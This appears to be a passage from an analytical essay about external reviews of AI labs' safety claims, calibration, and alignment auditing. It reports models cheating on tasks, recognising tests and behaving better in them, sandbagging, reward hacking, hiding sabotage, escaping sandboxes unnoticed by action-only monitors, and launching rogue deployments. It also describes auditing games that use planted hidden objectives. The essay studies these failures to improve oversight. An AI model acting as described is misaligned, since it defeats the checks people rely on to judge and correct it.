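The company revised parts of its report. Bowman and colleagues say that what they learned from drafting the report and working with the reviewers also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. The changes were meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The exercise therefore passes the fourth test, because the team changed what it does. The people who answered the checklist couldn't have learned from a general warning about overconfidence which fact to look up.

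METR also thought that some of Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4's behaviour, and about how reliably the company could monitor it, "may be overconfident." Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not be a complex task, because the model could have picked it up in training as a habit that required no thought. This slightly lowered METR's confidence that the risk was low, but METR still considered hidden misbehaviour unlikely, partly because the model wasn't very capable.

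METR had a similar doubt about Anthropic's practice audits. Auditors had identified the problem in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. But those models misbehaved often, in many situations and in surprising ways, so catching them didn't show that the auditors would catch a rare or subtle problem.

A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. METR called an issue significant if it added real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the main conclusion. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so Anthropic had answered more than half of the original objections.

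Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but didn't accept every criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report got a quicker and tougher review. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, sent comments on 25 February, received a revised version on 3 March and submitted its updated review on 4 March.

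Both reviews rated Anthropic's main claims one by one, so it is possible to count the verdicts:

| | Opus 4 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 10 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 4 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant weakness in the reasoning | 3 | 7 |
| Claims with a significant gap in the information given | 3 | 0 |

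Anthropic seems to have become better at presenting its evidence, but METR found its reasoning less convincing. The lists of claims aren't identical, and METR may have become stricter. The newer model was also more capable, so an argument that was good enough for Opus 4 may not have been enough for it. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals" from Anthropic's tests. Models may recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. METR also knew of several kinds of minor misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, METR found 19 runs on its own tasks in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't tested the two in exactly the same way. If an assessment misses small problems, it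 may also be missing larger ones.

The other main weakness was the evidence that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up.

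The five employees may have misunderstood the question, in which case following up was reasonable, but METR worried that the follow-up had also put pressure on them. And if nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, the follow-up could lower the number of worried employees but not raise it.

METR dropped some of its objections because Anthropic explained things privately. In one case, Anthropic said that its own experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had mistakes nobody had caught.

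The revised report answered two of METR's significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic's argument dealt mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although a model could also become misaligned at other stages of training. Another was that Anthropic should say more clearly what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. The revisions improved the argument, but METR's verdict on the conclusion was the same before and after.

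METR (2026) introduces both versions of the review and recommends reading the earlier one, because it covers the report as METR first received it. That version is more useful for studying overconfidence, since the company's final report also reflects what the reviewers caught and so is weaker evidence of how well the company judged its model without help.

METR also said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use could support METR's conclusion in March but not the earlier decision to release the model, and they are weak evidence about rare dangers.

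In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, which would "help calibrate expectations" and reveal surprises. In 2026 METR still found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could do. It also noticed that Anthropic's new report left out a useful condition from the 2025 report. The earlier report had stated that its conclusions depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because safeguards there might be weaker.

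### When the report didn't support its conclusion

METR came closest to rejecting a conclusion in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had become available since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

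Much of METR's criticism again concerned an employee survey. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how the questions were framed. It had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." A single answer makes little difference, but both of the counting problems METR found in Anthropic's surveys made the results look more reassuring.

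A larger objection was that Anthropic had overlooked what might happen before AI could do research entirely by itself. People could still be running every project while AI helped them finish in one year what used to take two. That could also be dangerous, because the company would have less time to notice and fix problems with each new model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic's section relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence during other projects, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. The review seems likely to have improved the argument, but it gave Anthropic no reason to change its conclusion, because METR agreed with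 it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, faster research had become one of the main issues. That month Anthropic published a new 186-page report, *Risk Report* (2026). Its table of contents divides the case about misalignment into eight claims and lists several ways the company might be wrong, for instance that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. In one section Claude reviews the assessment, although AI agents have tended to be overconfident when they review each other's work.

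The company had also found a mistake of its own, and this one did change a conclusion. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company took a less favourable view of its risk category for chemical and biological weapons of known types after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Any earlier assessment that assumed the classifiers were working would have been too reassuring, however careful the rest of its reasoning.

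In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In private, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

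Both versions are compatible with a best guess of, say, 1.9. But the public one sounds as if the company knew it hadn't reached the limit, while in the private one the company admits that it may have passed it. Even if Anthropic's researchers were perfectly calibrated, the public report would still have sounded more certain than they were. Calibration training can't fix that, but it helped to have an outsider who could compare the two versions.

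The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so it disagreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions as well as its argument.

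METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, separately estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

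METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautioned that the estimate was uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

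The November figure doesn't prove that the August statement was false, because the two measure different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that in August Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would have gone without AI. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 would give a factor of about 1.7, which is below two. What Anthropic had written in the private version is better evidence that the August report understated the speed-up.

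Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's official review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

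The reviewers also had something to learn, since Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If reviewers wrote down their predictions before seeing a company's private data, they could check how well calibrated they are and how much the data changed their minds.

### Testing models directly

A reviewer who reads a company's argument mostly answers the company's questions. Outsiders can also test the models themselves.

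In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and they published the results that August. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but it saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when a simulated user wanted help with something harmful. A rival knows the technology well and brings different tests, but it may go easy on a company that is testing its models in return, or be glad to find fault with a competitor. Because the models were already public, the results came too late to affect their release. Neither company examined the other's reasons for believing its models were safe.

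METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI answered a checklist like the one Anthropic later received, and that the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Honest answers are a reasonable basis for more confidence, but one of Anthropic's honest answers turned out to be wrong, and the error came to light only because METR asked for details. A completed checklist should therefore give a reviewer less confidence if nobody has checked its most important answers.

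In 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It found it plausible that the companies' own AI agents were both able and inclined to launch a small "rogue deployment," in which agents operate by themselves and nobody is aware of it (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

This is compatible with METR's agreement, only months earlier, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. A small group of unauthorised agents is much less serious than a catastrophe, and the later study covered the strongest models at four companies. Still, the later study gives readers a rather different impression from "very low but not negligible." METR might not have told the public about rogue deployments if it had only been assessing claims that a company had chosen to make.

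### On the company's terms

METR's reviews of Anthropic have depended on the company's consent. In March 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the company had trained the model, and said the omitted information wasn't important to its main conclusions. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which gave some protection against a veto because people would have noticed if the review never appeared.

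Anthropic still had a veto over the next review of its misalignment claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight." Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during its checks. When the August report came out, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review and hadn't used it.

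Reviewers have also had to rely on much information they couldn't verify. In 2025 METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for its models. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to compare their accounts with the company's, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. One interview is a weak check, though. If a fifth of the staff knew about a problem and interviewees were chosen at random, one interview would miss it 80% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time. The interviewees also weren't chosen at random, because Anthropic had asked for volunteers.

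The terms improved in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

However, Anthropic kept the right to redact, and deeper access gives it more to redact. In 2025 METR found the redactions small and reasonable. In March 2026 Anthropic made only five, and they had little influence on METR's conclusions. In the November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers.

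That is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could do real harm. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Other experts would need to see this evidence because they might interpret it differently.

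Reviews also take time, even when everyone cooperates. METR published its verdict on the automated research section on 5 November, but it covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. If METR is right that Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as it used to, the company made progress in that time that would have taken more than seven months at its old pace.

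## Which practices still work when a safety claim cannot be checked against an outcome?

METR and Anthropic may never find out whether they were right to call the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low. People in forecasting tournaments and calibration courses learn whether they were right when, for example, a vote takes place or the instructor shows them the answers. Whether a practice that helped them can also help a safety team depends on how closely a safety claim resembles the questions they answered.

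### How a safety claim differs from a forecast

| | Will the UN recognise a Palestinian state by a set date? | Will this training halve deception in next month's test? | Will this method keep future models honest in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the answer arrive? | On that date | Next month | Perhaps never |
| How many similar cases are there? | Many earlier votes | Dozens of experiments a year | Few or none |
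| Can the thing being judged react to a test? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the judges share assumptions? | Some | Many | Many |

Researchers in most fields can be wrong for a while without causing harm. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely believed in it until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up, and the delay did no harm. But if a company wrongly believes that a very capable model is safe, it may discover the mistake only by releasing the model.

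This contrast is slightly overstated for today's models, which misbehave in small ways all the time and so give their developers plenty of harmless feedback. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry that methods that succeed on these models may fail on far more capable ones.

The third row of the table has no real counterpart in forecasting. A model may behave differently because someone is testing it, whereas a volunteer's prediction doesn't change how diplomats vote. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in some of its simulated tests. It chose its case studies from runs in which the model's output didn't mention being tested, but it admits that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

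The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, thinks AI oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Companies typically have one AI agent watch another by reading its actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

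*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's numbers. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Researchers also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

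A good track record is weaker evidence for a safety team's claims than for a forecaster's. A team could predict its model's test results perfectly for a year and still be wrong about how the model acts in real use, if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

Feedback in calibration training and corrections based on a team's past forecasts both require claims whose outcomes can be checked. A premortem, a red team or a test agreed on by opponents can still be useful when the safety claim can't be checked, provided it leads to an experiment that the method could fail. Averaging several people's estimates can also work without a known outcome, but only if those people make different mistakes.

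### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do.

A company that wrongly treats the papers as independent could become far too confident that its model is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that the company starts with a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that each of the ten papers describes a test that an honest model would certainly pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the tests were independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes would lower the company's estimate of the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000.

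Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and that, if it is, a scheming model would pass every test. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is 2.46%, about a hundred times higher than the company thinks. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 2.44%. If the company instead investigated the theory and cut its doubt from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.3%.

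Calibration training on individual papers can't correct this, because the mistake is in how the company combines them. A more promising remedy is to write down which results depend on which assumptions and give each assumption a probability. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers already use to diagram such dependencies. They warn that nobody will know all the links, and that a new ability in the model could make many results fail together. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the diagram, but the conclusion would then depend on the judgment of whoever picks them.

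People's judgments can overlap in the same way. If ten reviewers' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of two independent reviewers, and the average of a thousand such reviewers would be hardly any better.

AI reviewers' errors may overlap even more than people's do, because copies of one model share the same training. Bowkis and colleagues add that training a model to win human approval removes the errors people notice but leaves the ones they miss. AI agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore choose a reviewer with different training and tools over more copies of the first reviewer.

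### Forty-one claims and three thousand trials

Two calculations show what a laboratory can learn by counting.

The first is about the team. Suppose its 90% claims are really true only 75% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, using a two-sided test that would wrongly accuse a calibrated team 5% of the time, the number of claims needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.90 − 0.75)]² ≈ 41

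The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single claim, and the denominator is the gap to detect. The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation gives a few more claims.

A team that made two such claims a week would have 41 in about five months. But the number needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. The team would need 12 claims if only 60% were true, and 316 if 85% were. The number also rises if claims tend to succeed or fail together. With claims in groups of five and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the team would need about 90 instead of 41.

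The second calculation estimates how many trials a company needs to be 95% confident that its model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

Companies already run tests on nearly this scale. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated audit at Anthropic produces about 2,100 transcripts per model, but from only about 700 starting instructions. If the three transcripts from each instruction nearly always had the same result, an audit that found no failures would support an upper limit of about 1 in 230 on the failure rate.

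Leaving out some kinds of task is a worse problem than running too few trials. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the company never tested, and the model fails in a tenth of them. Those failures alone amount to 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the company could run a million trials on the other 99% without seeing any of them. A model that recognises tests is an extreme case, because it behaves safely in every trial the company runs.

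A laboratory can find out in a few months whether its researchers are overconfident about claims whose outcomes become known, but repetition alone can't show whether a model is safe in situations the laboratory hasn't tried.

### Predicting experiments

When a safety claim can't be checked against an outcome, teams can instead score researchers on experiments that do have results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that the forecaster hasn't seen, or giving non-experts a problem that experts can mark. The non-experts are then in roughly the same position as experts who must judge work beyond their own understanding. They propose this for testing methods of supervising AI, but it would work just as well for testing premortems or devil's advocates. They also want to test AI agents on sets of correlated events, because an agent could forecast each event well and still combine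 the forecasts badly.

Someone can become good at predicting test results without learning whether the tests measure the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about training AI agents to predict the results of honesty tests, and it applies equally to people. If the tests miss a certain kind of lie, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will confidently and correctly predict that an AI telling such lies will pass.

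A team can partly check for this by making predictions about situations that are less and less like those it has already tested. Suppose that, of the claims it makes with 90% confidence, 88% are true when they concern another run of the same test, 78% when they concern the next model, and 65% when they concern tests written by outsiders. The team would then have good reason to be less than 90% confident in its claims about real use, which differs even more from what it has tested, though it couldn't calculate how much less.

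### Searching for a planted flaw

The other substitute is to create the right answer in advance. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran what they called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, then had teams who didn't know the objective look for it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, getting high scores in ways the developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

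Four teams are too few to say much about how often such searches succeed. The result is compatible with a true success rate of 20% or 99%. The game also lacked harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

People can't replay the auditing game once they know the answer, and Anthropic says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for reliable statistics. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because agents fixated on their early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

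A harder version measured confidence as well as success. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a team of three or four people examine five models, some of which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability in tests. The harmless models included some with odd habits, such as switching languages in mid-argument, that the opposing team had trained into them to attract suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models, then another 80 in which they could also train them. These were their probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

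| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The Brier scores work out to 0.63 for the first phase and 0.45 for the second, both far worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score. In both phases, the auditors gave the harmless models a higher average probability of sandbagging than the models that were sandbagging, so they failed on discrimination as well as calibration. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

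In that phase, the auditors gave four models a more than 90% chance of being harmful, and three of the four were harmless. If those probabilities had been right and the errors independent, this would happen about once in 700 games. But the auditors had relied mostly on the same kind of evidence, the models' written answers, so one misleading method could have caused several errors. They had played an easier practice game beforehand and learned their results. That feedback evidently wasn't enough to make them cautious, though we can't tell from a single team whether it helped.

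With more time, the auditors might have done better. They didn't train any model on the type of task where Oak was sandbagging, and a later check showed that doing so would probably have exposed it. Training on one correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models on the tasks where they had been underperforming. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't reliably identify a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first deciding whether it is there. Steps like this can sometimes make a company's decisions safer without improving its calibration.

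Anthropic's auditors did far better on an easier problem. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results of an automated audit. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage training above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for each harmless one. His Brier score was therefore no worse than about 0.10.

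The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but it left the sabotage out of the overall report for the other two, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. A manager who read only the overall report would have been falsely reassured about those two. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

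The sandbagging auditors faced opponents who were trying to fool them, while Bowman's saboteurs sometimes wrote down what they were doing, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.10 doesn't show that one set of auditors had better judgment. A company that plants only obvious flaws could teach its auditors to be overconfident.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The way researchers plant a flaw affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and set an AI agent to find them. They taught some models the behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, and they used either a weaker or a stronger method to stop the models from disclosing it. Averaged across its tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination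 and 22.2% on the hardest. These figures overstate how well it can identify a hidden behaviour, because it had ten guesses per model and wrong guesses were not penalised.

In the study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours on the easiest models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest. They warn that tests built around one kind of training could create "false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets."

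Planted flaws may be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose. By comparing a model's internal activity before and after this training, an AI agent could often work out the purpose, even from text unrelated to it. Ordinary training mixes many aims and should leave much fainter traces.

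But a planted flaw can also be too hard to find, at least for some tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages the model in other ways, such as by making its conversation worse. In one set of 19 models, a common tool for reading a model's internal activity recovered the planted behaviour better when the model had kept more of its general abilities. A tool that fails on a damaged model might work on an undamaged one, so a company can't estimate its success rate on real flaws by subtracting a fixed amount from its rate on planted ones.

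The best evidence would come from using the same auditors on both planted and natural flaws. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, and it also found some natural ones in Claude Opus 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual talk. But nobody knows how many natural flaws it missed, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with the seven out of ten.

A company could use its old models to get a rough estimate of how well tests with planted flaws measure auditors' skill. It could choose models whose flaws came to light only after release and give them to auditors who haven't heard about those flaws. If the auditors who find the most planted flaws also find the most of these, planted tests are a reasonable guide to skill. This check would probably be too easy, because it includes only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

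The difference matters when an audit finds nothing. An audit might catch 70% of planted flaws. For a company that was 60% sure its model had no serious flaw, a clean result justifies 83% confidence if the audit also catches 70% of natural flaws, but only 68% if it catches 30% of them. A poor result on planted flaws is easier to interpret, because a company has little reason to trust clean reports from auditors who miss the kinds of flaws it already knows about.

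### A trial on real projects

Nobody seems to have tested any of these practices on working alignment teams by assigning them at random. A trial could run like this, with a premortem as the practice:

1. Each team writes ten claims about its method, each with a date and a measurement, and its members privately give their probabilities.
2. An outside organiser keeps a copy of the method as it stands, then randomly assigns half of the projects to a premortem and the rest to an ordinary review of the same length.
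3. Everyone gives new probabilities for the same claims and says whether they would use the method.
4. Six months later, outsiders who know neither the assignments nor the probabilities test the claims, both on the stored copy and on the version the team went on to build.

The teams write their claims before the assignment so that a premortem can't lead them to choose easier ones. They need the stored copy of the original method because a good premortem may change the method. Suppose a team lowers its estimate to 60%, fixes the problem and then succeeds. The team would look underconfident if only the improved version were judged, even though its doubts about the original were correct. The stored copy also lets the outsiders test methods that a team has abandoned, which matters because dropping a bad method may be a premortem's most valuable result.

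Asking for probabilities both before and after the premortem or ordinary review greatly reduces the number of claims the trial needs. Suppose 75% of the claims are true and the premortem lowers every 90% estimate to 80%, which improves the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. Detecting that improvement by comparing the two groups' final scores would take about 3,700 claims per group, because chance variation in which claims come true would hide it. Comparing each claim's score before and after would take about 150 per group, if the ordinary review barely changes people's answers. Claims from one project tend to succeed or fail together, and a correlation of 0.1 would raise the number to about 285, or roughly 30 projects per group.

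In this example the premortem has produced only a bias shift, but the same before-and-after record would also reveal any gain in discrimination.

Sixty projects are probably too many for one company, so several would have to take part. With five people per project and four hours for each exercise, the teams would spend 1,200 hours. If the outsiders needed four hours per claim, testing would take another 2,400. The total of 3,600 hours is about what two people work in a year, a small expense for a large AI company. The harder part would be persuading the companies to let outsiders test unfinished methods and publish the results.

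The trial would have other weaknesses. Researchers talk to one another and change projects, so some of the control teams would pick up the practice. Both groups would know they were going to be scored, which may make them more careful than usual and hide part of the benefit. The results would arrive after the models were out of date.

The most serious weakness is that the outsiders' tests could be wrong. Suppose a premortem leads a team to suspect that its model can detect when it is being tested, and the team lowers its confidence in the safety claim from 90% to 60%. If the suspicion is right, the model may pass the outsiders' test as well. The organisers would then mark the claim as true, and the team's Brier score would worsen from 0.01 to 0.16 because the team had noticed a real problem. To guard against this, the organisers could also give every team a few models with planted flaws,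 including some that misbehave only when they detect no sign of a test. The organisers would know the right answer for those models without relying on a test.
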